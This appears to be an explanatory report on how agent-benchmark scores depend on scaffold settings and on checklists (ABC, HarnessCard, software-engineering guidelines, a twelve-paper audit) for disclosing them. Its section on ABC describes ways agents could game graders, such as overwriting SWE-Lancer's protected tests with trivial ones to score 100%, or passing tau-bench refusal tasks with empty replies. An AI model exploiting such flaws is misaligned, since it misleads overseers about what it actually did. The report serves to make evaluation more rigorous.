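# Reporting checklists for scaffolding parameters in agentic and multi-agent benchmarks

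## What scaffolding parameters are and how they enter a score

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that tests how well a large language model acts over many steps, for instance when it repairs software, handles a customer's request or shares a resource with other agents. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To make it act, developers surround it with a scaffold, which many sources call a harness, made up of prompts, tools, memory, parsers and control code. A scaffolding parameter is any setting of the scaffold, or of the interaction between agents, that the experimenter could have chosen differently. Reporting checklists call for authors to state these settings next to the score, because the score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating both.

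Scaffold settings can affect scores substantially. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, changed only the scaffold on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants and saw accuracy move by as much as 28 percentage points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a smaller test on 15 customer-service tasks, in which changing one option lowered GPT-4o's average reward from 0.667 to 0.400. But in the same paper, a rerun of another model with nothing changed scored 0.867, up from 0.733, so a fair part of any such gap at this sample size may be chance. Scaffolds can also have little effect. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored about 60,000 answers to safety questions from six models, with and without scaffolds, and found that the scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. One plausible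 reason is that settings have fewer chances to affect the answer to a short question than the result of a long task.

### One agent, one run

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own computer. If a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the scaffold puts that request at the end of a longer prompt. The prompt starts with standing instructions and a list of the tools the model may call, followed by messages about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, then any instructions from the user's configuration, and then the current directory.

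The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, here a shell command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold reads the call out of the model's output (parsing), executes it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. Scaffolds may also set their own stopping rule, such as a maximum number of steps.

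Between queries the model retains nothing except what the scaffold puts back in front of it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write one step as

a_t ~ π_θ( · | c(s_t) )

where s_t is the full state of the run at step t, c is the scaffold's rule for building a context out of that state, π_θ is the model, and a_t is the output sampled from it. The model never has s_t, only c(s_t). Two scaffolds with different rules c therefore give the same model different inputs at every step of the same task. The difference grows sharper when the history outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process in one query. The scaffold must then drop or summarise something, and a fact that disappears at that point is gone unless the agent looks it up again.

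A separate program, the evaluation code, launches the tasks, collects the results and computes the score. Anthropic calls it the evaluation harness, which is one reason to avoid the word "harness" on its own. A run is one episode from start to stop (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). An agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Whoever writes the evaluation code has to decide whether to count the agent's message or the reservation, and Anthropic counts the reservation.

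### Several agents

Adding a second agent gives each model a new kind of input, because one agent's actions and messages can enter the other agents' histories. Each agent also has its own system prompt. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the design choices this creates with a simulation called GovSim. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The stock left at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit, but a stock below 5 tons collapses permanently. The agents submit their catches privately, and the program executes them all at once and publishes what each agent took. The agents then talk freely before the next month. All receive the same instructions, which the researchers worded to avoid priming greed or cooperation. One of the main scores is the share of runs in which the resource lasts twelve months. GPT-4o, the best of the models tested,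 reached 53.3% across the lake and two other scenarios with the same arithmetic.

Little of this follows from the idea of a shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) also had agents share a renewable resource, an electricity reserve. They used four copies of one model, told each to maintain its own supply, and gave the agents no way to communicate or see what the others had contributed or withdrawn. Both designs are defensible, but they are unlikely to lead to the same conclusions about a model, since Piatti and colleagues found that communication reduced overuse of the resource in GovSim by 21%.

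How information is presented to an agent is also a choice. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They showed the past rounds to some players as a table and to others as a narrative, with the same moves and payoffs in each.

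### The six parameters

Most of these choices fall under six headings.

A system prompt gives a model standing instructions before the task begins. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two prompts meant to get a model to use tools. The prompt from the benchmark BFCL is about 200 words long and specifies only an output format. The one from the agent library smolagents is about 2,000 words long and includes worked examples and a procedure for planning and replanning.

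A persona is the character, role or goals that a prompt assigns to an agent. Ye and colleagues gave their players the persona of a strategic participant who maximises long-term payoff and studies the opponent for exploitable patterns. They wrote it as prose, a bulleted list and a table, and switching from prose to bullets changed one model's cooperation rate by 75 percentage points.

Turn order is the sequence in which agents speak or act, including whether they act simultaneously. In GovSim, agents harvest simultaneously, so none can react to another's catch in the same month. If they fished one after another and could see each other's catches, the last agent would know how many fish remained.

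Framework version means the release of the software library, such as LangGraph or AutoGen, on which a scaffold runs. The release of a ready-made scaffold, such as Codex CLI, matters too. OpenAI bundles default instructions for each model into Codex, so an update can change the prompt even if the experimenter changes nothing. Early releases summarised a long conversation only when the user typed a command, but Codex now does this automatically once the text passes a set length. The same long task can therefore leave a model with a different history under a different release.

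Decoding settings control how the scaffold or the model's provider samples the output. The best known is temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. Piatti and colleagues set it to zero for reproducibility and still repeated every simulation with five random seeds. Ye and colleagues used 0.3. Recording the temperature doesn't fully specify a model's behavior, since Zhu and colleagues point out that the same weights can behave differently under different inference engines, the programs that run a model.

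Message format covers how the scaffold presents messages, history and tool calls to the model, and how it reads the model's replies. A scaffold can present actions, tool results and errors as separate fields or combine them into one flat chat. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a strict parser records a tool call with a stray comma as a failure, while a permissive one repairs the call and carries on. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, a reply that the program could not read after one retry counted as a move to defect, so a formatting fault could be recorded as uncooperative behaviour.

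### Disclosing, fixing and varying

An author can disclose, fix, or vary any of these parameters. Disclosing a parameter means stating its value. Fixing it means keeping that value the same in every condition being compared. Varying it means running the evaluation with at least two values and reporting the results for each.

Evaluators can fix a scaffold without disclosing it, as when a laboratory tests ten models in one private scaffold, or disclose scaffolds without fixing them, as when a leaderboard collects well-documented entries from many teams. Zhang and colleagues express a benchmark score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H, and complain that publications usually give B(M, H\*) for a single H\* and name only M. Disclosure supplies the missing H\*. Fixing H\* for all models produces a ranking under that harness, but someone has to run the models in a different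 scaffold to learn whether the order still holds there. Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to fix the scaffold whenever the aim is to compare models, while Zhang and colleagues accept either a fixed scaffold or a deliberately varied one and insist on disclosure in both cases.

Disclosure lets a second team rebuild the setup and check the number. A similar result confirms what that setup produces, but doesn't show what would happen with a different setup that another careful author might have chosen for the same question. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a public goods game, run in English and in Vietnamese, in which players pay into a common pot that is multiplied and shared out. Cooperation began at roughly 40 to 60% in both languages, but with Vietnamese prompts it often dropped faster and ended lower. A complete record of the English prompts would have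 let another team reproduce the English results but not predict the Vietnamese ones.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) separates repeating GovSim's original experiment from extending it. The extensions cover new models, Japanese prompts, groups of mixed models, and a version in which the shared resource is harmful and the agents must remove it. Repeating the original setup tests whether the published result was an accident or an error. The Japanese prompts test whether that result depended on the language of the instructions, a separate question that needs its own runs.

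Disclosure is still necessary, because nobody can vary a setting whose original value is unknown. Varying settings also takes many runs. Two values for each of six parameters give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, which at 30 runs each means 1,920 runs for one model. Authors will have to leave most combinations untested, and readers can judge that selection only if the report states it.

### The example evaluation

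The rest of this report illustrates its advice with a hypothetical example whose numbers are invented. Three agents, all copies of one model, draw on a limited resource over four rounds. Each agent acts once per round, so a run has 12 turns. The score is the share of runs in which the agents' total withdrawals stay within the limit, which is 80% in the baseline setup.

To get that far the author had to settle at least the following.

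| Setting | The author's choice | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | States the rules first and the limit last | States the limit first |
| Personas | One sentence, the same for all three agents | The same content as a short table |
| Turn order | A, then B, then C in every round | A new random order each round, or all at once |
| Framework version | The release installed when the project began | The release current at publication |
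| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 500 tokens per reply | Temperature 0, same token limit |
| Message format: history | A chat transcript | A table of past withdrawals |
| Visibility | Every agent receives all messages and withdrawals | Agents receive only the remaining total |
| Unreadable replies | One retry, then a withdrawal of zero | One retry, then the run counts as a failure |

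Some of these choices have a predictable effect. Recording an unreadable reply as zero makes it easier to stay within the limit, so a model that often garbles its replies would look more restrained than it is. For most of the others, even the sign of the effect is hard to guess. The agents also respond to one another's moves. Under the author's turn order and visibility rule, agent A's first withdrawal appears in the history for all eleven turns that follow, so anything that changes that withdrawal can affect the rest of the run.

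A safety claim such as "the model is cooperative" is particularly risky because it concerns how the model will behave in deployment, where other people will write different prompts, while the evidence may come from a single prompt. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore favour evaluations that specify the interaction environment over treating cooperation as a stable property of a model.

Averaging over several models does not solve this problem. In Gringras's tests, a scaffold that splits each question into parts and queries the model on each part separately lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same items. Splitting also removed the multiple-choice options from most of the parts, so the changes in score may come as much from the measurement as from the models.

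## What published checklists ask authors to report

Three published checklists cover much of what an author might report about an agent benchmark score, and each addresses a different fault. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) helps find benchmarks that pass agents which have not done the task. A set of guidelines for software engineering research addresses studies that nobody else can repeat. HarnessCard, a short form, addresses gains that are credited to the model when the scaffold may have produced them. An author may need more than one checklist, because a study that uses a benchmark with sound tests can still leave its prompt undisclosed, and documenting a scaffold fully does not rule out that an idle agent would pass the benchmark.

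### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced ABC, a checklist for agentic benchmarks, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The NeurIPS version is titled *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). To find benchmarks that matter in practice, the team searched eight AI companies' model announcements and technical reports from January 2024 to March 2025, and added benchmarks that had won academic awards. They narrowed the resulting 78 benchmarks to 17 that test agents. They based the checklist on good practice in those 17, published reports of faults, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks.

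ABC rests on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the evaluation code records a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. Together they give a chain:

has the target ability ⇔ completes the task ⇔ receives a pass

If either link breaks, the score no longer measures the ability.

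UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* gives the wording of all 43 items: 20 on outcome validity (numbered I), 10 on task validity (II) and 13 on reporting (III). The paper labels the same groups O, T and R.

Which outcome items apply depends on how the benchmark grades. If the evaluation code searches the agent's reply for the right answer, it has to handle negation and agents that list every possible answer. If a language model does the grading, developers need evidence that its verdicts agree with human ones. If unit tests do the grading, developers have to check the tests. The task items include clearing leftover data between runs, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, and showing that each task has a solution. For the reporting items, developers should publish the evaluation code, estimate the effect of flaws they cannot remove, give confidence intervals, and state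 the scores of human experts and of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the list to ten benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and none met every reporting item. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The evaluation code passes an agent on these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returns empty responses passes all of them. They make up 38% of the airline tasks, so this agent outscores one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35% on the same set.

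SWE-bench Verified has a different weakness. Agents write patches for real software issues, and a patch counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which can miss important cases. Earlier work that Zhu, Jin and colleagues cite found that agents could pass without a correct patch on 5.2% of the tasks, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. Graders can also fail on very simple answers. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang's blog post about the project, describes a WebArena task about the duration of a route, in which the benchmark accepted "45 + 8 minutes" although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

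According to the paper, such faults can distort measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. The most extreme case is SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Its tests sit in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite the contents without the password, replace each test with a trivial one such as "1 equals 1", and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. The possibility of cheating this way doesn't show that any published SWE-Lancer score is wrong. An agent can exploit the fault only if its scaffold gives it access to the file system.

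Two other results are closer to direct measurements of error. KernelBench checks agent-written GPU code on random inputs but never varies their shape or memory layout. When the team re-examined code from an earlier study, they found the benchmark had overestimated the share of correct programs by 31%. In OSWorld's Chrome section, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

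The team tested ABC as a repair tool by revising CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers hidden data from the delay. CVE-Bench had counted this attack as successful if the SLEEP command appeared in the database log, but the command can appear there without running, and this had inflated performance by 32.5%. In trial runs, agents also succeeded at another attack suspiciously often because they could reach the target server directly over the internal network. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%. The team reports that the revision reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points overall and that cybersecurity experts confirmed this. Zhu is also the first author of the CVE-Bench paper, so an outside reviewer using ABC might find fewer problems because they would know the benchmark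 less well.

Applying the items also takes judgement, and the paper is not fully consistent. Its main text criticizes WebArena for using a language model as a grader without validating it, but the assessment in the appendix gives WebArena the point for that item because its developers had measured the grader's accuracy. The reasons given for each item are therefore more informative than the total ABC score.

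Of the six scaffolding parameters, ABC names none outright. Three items come near:

- Item II.1 requires clear versions for all tools. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, failed it because its prompt left out the versions of Python and PyTorch. The item covers software that the agent uses, and a benchmark could pass it without naming the release of LangGraph or AutoGen underneath the scaffold.
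- Item I.h.1 requires the task description to state the answer format. This is a small part of message format, and its purpose is to inform the agent.
- Item III.6 requires developers to state whether the benchmark evaluates a model or an agent framework. SWE-bench Verified passed by being designed for both, with no need to list any scaffold's settings.

The checklist does not mention system prompts, personas, turn order or decoding settings. This fits its intended users, who are mostly benchmark builders, because whoever enters an agent often supplies the scaffold later.

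Applying ABC would still reveal a serious problem in the example evaluation. An unreadable reply counts as a withdrawal of zero, so three agents that return nothing would stay within the limit in every run and score 100%, against 80% for the real model. Running the trivial-agent baseline in item III.13 would show this and takes almost no effort. τ-bench, WebArena, SWE-Lancer and MLE-bench did not report one.

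### Guidelines for software engineering studies

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) starts from a poor record of reproduction. It cites a check of 85 papers from two 2024 conferences, 18 of which had used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of those 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

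Twenty-two researchers wrote the eight guidelines, which they last revised in June 2026. The guidelines cover seven types of study, including benchmarking. Each guideline separates what authors "must" do, which is typically to disclose something, from what they "should" do, which is typically advice on method. Authors are expected to briefly justify departing from this advice if doing so could weaken the study.

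Authors must publish all their prompts in the supplementary material and show representative examples in the paper. If they use a template, they must mark which parts are fixed and which change. If a program assembles prompts during a run, they must document its code or rules. This matters for multi-agent work, where most of what an agent reads is history assembled by the scaffold. Authors must also state which model, version and configuration received each prompt.

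For agentic systems, they must describe:

- each agent's role, such as planner, executor or coordinator, and whether there is one agent or several;
- the reasoning framework, meaning the procedure the agent follows to reach a decision, such as chain-of-thought (writing out intermediate steps), self-reflection or dialogue over several turns;
- the communication flows, and how agents interact with tools and users.

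The guideline's summary lists "communication flows" among the requirements, but the detailed recommendations don't specify what to report about them, so an author could reasonably state only who receives whose messages. Baltes and colleagues are more specific about tools. Authors must summarise which tools the model could call and should publish the full list, because the wording of the tool descriptions and the order of the tools can influence which one the model selects.

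The guidelines require papers to report the model's exact name and version, the date of the study, and every setting the authors configured that affects the output. They recommend reporting default values too, because providers may change them. One three-sentence example in the guidelines gives a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 512 tokens, a random seed, the date of the run and the provider's identifier for its backend configuration.

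If an agreement with a company prevents authors from publishing a prompt in full, they should provide summaries and representative examples. If they can share part of a prompt, they must anonymise personal details, replace proprietary code with placeholders, and highlight their changes. If a vendor keeps a commercial tool's system prompt secret, authors must report what they can see and list the rest as a limitation. They should also record the tool's version and the date of use, since vendors change these prompts between releases.

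Baltes and colleagues also tell reviewers that a study of an opaque product can be a valid, though weaker, contribution, but that authors must fully disclose their scientific instruments. For agent benchmarks, how much must be disclosed therefore depends on the scaffold's role in the study. If somebody evaluates Codex CLI as a product, its scaffold is part of what is being studied, and some of it may legitimately stay hidden. If a laboratory ranks ten models by running them through a private scaffold, the scaffold is the measuring instrument, and under this principle the laboratory must disclose it fully even if it is confidential.

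Not everyone thinks all of this disclosure is worth the work. Baltes and colleagues contrast their position with guidelines for human-computer interaction by Navarro and colleagues, who consider the burden on authors and would have them publish prompts according to how central each is to the paper's claims. Selective disclosure requires authors to know which prompts are central, and the experiments on scaffolds suggest that they often can't. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, changing whether a persona was in prose or bullets had a large effect on one model, but few authors would have thought that detail worth reporting. Publishing a prompt file as supplementary material also takes little effort. The case for selection is stronger for the paper's main text, where space is short.

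Reviewers should normally ask for only minor revisions when prompts or settings are missing, unless so much is missing that they cannot judge the method.

### HarnessCard

In the preprint *Harness Engineering for Language Agents*, which has not been peer reviewed, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that papers credit models with gains that may partly come from the scaffold. They collected 63 works on the subject and tagged the aspects of the scaffold that each one emphasised. Ten of the 25 engineering notes, protocols and technical articles emphasised control, which includes standing instructions and rules, compared with 5 of the 38 academic papers and benchmarks. They acknowledge that the collection is selective and the tags are a matter of interpretation, so these counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

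Their remedy is HarnessCard, a form with nine required fields and two recommended ones. The right-hand column below shows the form filled in for the example evaluation.

| Field | What to disclose | Entry for the example evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version, decoding settings, fine-tuning | One model for all three agents; temperature 0.7; at most 500 tokens per reply |
| Control artifacts | System instructions, rules, schemas, tests, criteria for finishing | The system prompt, with the rules first and the limit last |
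| Runtime policy | Memory, summarising, retries, budgets | Full chat transcript; one retry, then a withdrawal of zero; four rounds |
| Action substrate | Tools, code execution, interface schemas | Withdrawing from the resource; no other tools |
| Execution topology | One agent or several, planner and reviewer roles, routing | Three agents with equal roles |
| Feedback stack | Tests, graders, human interventions | None during a run |
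| Governance layer | Permissions, sandboxing, audit support | No special permissions |
| Observability | Stored traces, cost logs, categories of failure | A transcript of each run, with unreadable replies marked |
| Evaluation protocol | Tasks, number of runs, success criteria, treatment of variance | Number of runs; share of runs within the limit |
| Release artifacts (recommended) | Prompts, configurations, traces, environment setup | Prompts, code and transcripts |
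| Known limitations and risks (recommended) | Unresolved failures, limits on transfer to other settings | Only one prompt and one turn order tested |

The form is quick to complete and shows the retry rule clearly enough that a reader could spot the problem with idle agents. But the execution topology entry, though a reasonable way to fill in that field, omits that A always acts before B and C. The personas also have no field of their own. A careful author would list them under control artifacts with the system prompt, but a card without them would look just as complete.

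A completed card can also be too vague to use. He et al. include an example card for a coding agent to show the expected level of detail. It describes the retry policy as "bounded retries", with no number, and the model as a "frontier coding model" with effort "tuned for long tasks". It gives no decoding settings, although the form requires them. The example had no real values to report because it describes no particular product, but another team could not rebuild an agent from a card with this little detail. The prompt and configuration files that would supply the missing details fall under release artifacts, which are only recommended.

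Developers of proprietary scaffolds may describe them in more general terms if they state what they withheld. Baltes and colleagues are stricter about scientific instruments.

He et al. call HarnessCard a proposal, not a validated standard. They have not yet tested it with authors or reviewers, so they don't know which fields are sufficient and which are too burdensome. For now, it works best as a summary at the front of a fuller record.

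### Coverage of the six parameters

The table compares the three checklists on the parameters from the previous section. "Disclose" means authors have to state the value. No entry is "vary", because none of the three requires authors to test a second value of any of these parameters. The table leaves out rollout cards, TRAILS, and a schema drawn from an audit of twelve papers.

| Proposal | System prompt | Persona | Turn order | Framework version | Decoding settings | Message format |
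|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Partly: versions of the agent's tools | Not mentioned | Partly: format of the answer |
| Software engineering guidelines | Disclose | Disclose | Partly: communication flows | Partly: version of a ready-made tool | Disclose | Partly: rules for assembling prompts; exact formatting is a "should" |
| HarnessCard | Disclose | Not mentioned | Partly: routing | Not mentioned | Disclose | Partly: tool schemas and the policy for summarising history |

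Only Baltes and colleagues explicitly mention personas. They require authors to report role-playing instructions and personas mainly in studies where models stand in for human participants. An experiment with three agents sharing a resource counts as such a study if its author wants to learn about people rather than about the model. Either way, the general requirement to publish all prompts covers any persona written into a prompt.

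Turn order does not appear by name in any of the three. Communication flows and routing both concern who sends what to whom, so an author can describe them completely without stating who goes first or whether agents act at the same time. Readers may be able to recover the order from published code or logs of each run, but the guidelines recommend publishing those without requiring it.

Several requirements each cover part of message format. The software engineering guidelines come closest to covering it fully, because reporting the rules for assembling a prompt should reveal whether the agent receives past rounds as a transcript or a table. Reporting details such as whitespace and the marks around a block of code is recommended rather than required. Yet Baltes and colleagues themselves cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which prompt formatting alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage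 points. Sclar and colleagues also found that a format's performance with one model is only weakly related to its performance with another, so they question comparing models on a single, arbitrarily chosen format.

Disclosing the format does not answer that objection. The guideline on prompts has authors explain how they compared versions if they tried several, but it doesn't require them to try more than one. He and colleagues go further in their research agenda and recommend changing one layer of the scaffold at a time while holding the model fixed, but HarnessCard has no field for the results.

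## Recording the setup of each agent

HarnessCard's example shows how vague a completed form can be. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, wrote rules for how exact each entry must be after they failed to reconcile two published results. A paper and a blog post reported SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. One team had used its own agent loop and the other had used the benchmark's official one. The official loop's version tag had since changed, so it was hard to establish even which version that team had run.

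One audit schema has five fields: benchmark identity (the tasks and grader, with their versions), harness specification, inference settings, cost reporting and failure breakdown. An auditor scores each applicable field 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, then averages the scores. A full score should mean that a competent reader could attempt a faithful rerun.

Harness specification and inference settings cover the setup of a single agent, and the table below splits them into twelve entries. Moghadasi and Ghaderi give explicit thresholds for the environment image and the sampling method. The other rows extend the same principle, that a full entry identifies one exact thing.

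| Entry | Full disclosure | Partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The exact text, or a hash of a published text | A summary or excerpt |
| Tool list | Names, descriptions and parameters, as the model receives them | Names only |
| Scaffold | Name and commit | Name only, or name and tag |
| Framework | Release number and a list of installed library versions | Name only |
| Model | Exact identifier and run date | An alias such as "gpt-4o" with no date |
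| Inference engine | Name and version, or the provider's API | Name without version |
| Temperature | The value, and any other sampling settings | "Greedy decoding" or "default settings" |
| Token limit | Maximum per reply and per task | One of the two |
| Seed | The value, or a statement that the provider offers none | "Fixed seed" |
| Attempts per task | The number and the rule for combining them | The number only |
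| Stopping rule | Limits on steps, tokens, time and retries | "Bounded retries" |
| Environment image | A digest of the contents | A repository tag |

### Prompt, tools and code

Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash of the system prompt in place of the prompt itself. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing one character of the text changes the hash. A second team can use it to confirm that they have the right prompt, but nobody can recover the prompt from it, so the text still has to be available somewhere. A short prompt can go in the paper. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) prints its whole system prompt, about 60 words, with a table of the ten tools and the limit of ten iterations per run.

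The sample manifest from Moghadasi and Ghaderi lists tools only by name, such as "bash" and "edit". It omits the tool descriptions, which Baltes and colleagues warn can influence which tool the model chooses.

A commit identifies one exact state of a code repository, whereas maintainers can move a tag to a different state. Maintainers can also upload new contents under an old tag of a Docker image, which packages the operating system, libraries and files that the agent works with. Somebody who follows the same instructions a year later may then get a different environment. A digest avoids this because Docker computes it from the image's contents. A published build recipe is only a partial substitute. For example, MLE-bench supplies a command for building its image locally, but the resulting digest varies from build to build.

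Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not include a separate entry for the framework the scaffold is built on. If the image contains the framework, the image digest identifies the framework's version. If the scaffold runs outside the image, authors have to state that version separately.

### Model, decoding and attempts

A provider can silently point an alias such as "gpt-4o" at a different model. Two papers that used the same alias nine months apart may therefore have tested different models, and without run dates readers cannot use the provider's announcements to check which model each paper tested.

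The term "greedy decoding", or decoding at temperature 0, does not specify the inference engine or the token limit. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi, common engines such as vLLM and llama.cpp handle stop sequences, cached text and batches of requests differently, and a small difference early in a task can change everything after it. They did not measure how often engines, moved tags or changed aliases alter a score, so the size of these risks is unknown.

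In *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*, Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026) began with token limits of 224 and 256, taken from earlier studies. In pilot runs, their agents often needed more tokens to finish reasoning and state an answer, so the team raised the limits to between 1,024 and 1,200. At the original limits, some of the wrong answers would have been answers that the limit had cut off.

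The number of attempts is hard to interpret without the rule for combining their results. Suppose a model solves a task on 40% of independent attempts and gets five attempts. Its average score is 40%. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and its chance of succeeding every time is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. An author could report any of these three figures as the result of five attempts.

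### What twelve papers disclosed

Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied their schema to the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs without acting in an environment. One auditor went through each paper and its repository once.

| Paper | Score | Harness | Inference | Identity | Failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
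| AgentBench | 0.70 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| WebArena | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MLE-bench | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OSWorld | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GAIA | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| SWE-bench | 0.20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of eight agent papers | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
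| Mean of four static papers | 0.66 | n/a | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

No agent paper gets full marks for its harness, and none identifies its environment image by digest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that this field, which static benchmarks don't have, lowers the agent papers' mean score. Their own scores don't support this, since the mean without the field would be 0.36. The gap between agent and static papers comes from benchmark identity, cost and failures. Agent papers scored slightly higher than static ones on inference settings.

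The SWE-bench paper states the number of problems (2,294) and the rule for passing, but not the version of the dataset or grader, so it gets 0.5 for identity. It gets 0 for its harness because it tests models directly with a prompt template and describes no tools, stopping rule or image. The auditor could have marked that field as not applicable, which would have raised the total from 0.20 to 0.25. For inference, the paper states greedy decoding and one patch per problem, but not the engine, seed or date. It reports the cost of training a model but not of running the evaluation, and it discusses failures without counting them.

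AgentBench gets 1 for identity because its paper gives task counts for all eight environments and the formula for weighting them. The paper describes the prompts and turn limits, which range from 8 to 35, but does not specify an image. It states a temperature of 0 and a single attempt, and counts runs by how they ended in each environment. AgentBench gets 0 for cost because the paper gives the number of model calls but not tokens or prices.

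These two cases show a weakness in the scoring. Both papers report greedy decoding and one attempt per task, and both omit the engine for open-weight models, yet SWE-bench gets 0.5 for inference and AgentBench gets 1. The written rule requires only the sampling method and the number of attempts, so SWE-bench would get 1 under it, raising its total to 0.30. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that AgentBench was borderline and that a second auditor might change two or three scores.

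There are other reasons to treat the numbers as approximate. The auditor scored OSWorld and MLE-bench from their abstracts and repository pages because the full papers failed to load in the format used for the audit. The text gives all eight agent benchmarks 0.5 for identity, but the table gives AgentBench 1.0, which matches the published mean of 0.56. The sample also includes only papers that introduced benchmarks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect later papers that report SWE-bench scores to do better on the harness field because those papers discuss their scaffolds, but they did not audit any.

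Every score of 0 reflected an omission, and the auditor found no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that scaffolds should write these records automatically, which they think would help more than stricter peer review.

### Evidence on frameworks

Rasheed and colleagues built the same pair of agents in 22 frameworks, with one agent answering questions and the other checking the answers. They used GPT-5.2 at temperature 0 with identical prompts and ran each task three times. The tasks were reasoning questions from BBH (mixed puzzles), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (grade-school maths). They report that twelve frameworks had a mean accuracy between 74.6% and 75.9%, but their table puts thirteen in that range.

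Several other frameworks failed, mostly because of how they handled history and errors. Camel repeatedly built histories too long for the model's context window and had to shorten them, and it had not finished BBH after 11 days. Upsonic queried the model again whenever it could not extract an answer in the expected format, adding earlier prompts and outputs to each new call. The run cost $1,434 in one day before the team stopped it. AutoGen's agents exchanged so many messages that they used up the API quota. Its accuracy was 91% on ARC but 5% on GSM8K.

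A different configuration might have prevented some of these failures, so they are weak evidence against the frameworks themselves. They are a stronger reason to record retry limits and the rule for trimming history, since a reader could not infer either from the framework's name.

The close agreement among the successful frameworks also calls for caution. All thirteen scored about 44% on GSM8K, which Rasheed and colleagues attribute to the model's weakness in arithmetic. Yet they also report that GPT-5.2 scored 40% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. A model that capable should find grade-school problems easy, so a fault in the shared prompts or evaluation code seems at least as likely. Such a fault could hide differences between frameworks.

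In *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)*, Amini, Benajiba and colleagues (2025) defined agents in a portable format and ran the same definitions in four frameworks. The best framework depended on the benchmark. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, LangGraph and WayFlow behaved similarly. CrewAI had the highest F1 score, a measure of accuracy, but took 55% to 140% longer per question, depending on the model. AutoGen did worse on these questions but best on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, where its responses were slower. The researchers work at Oracle, which develops WayFlow.

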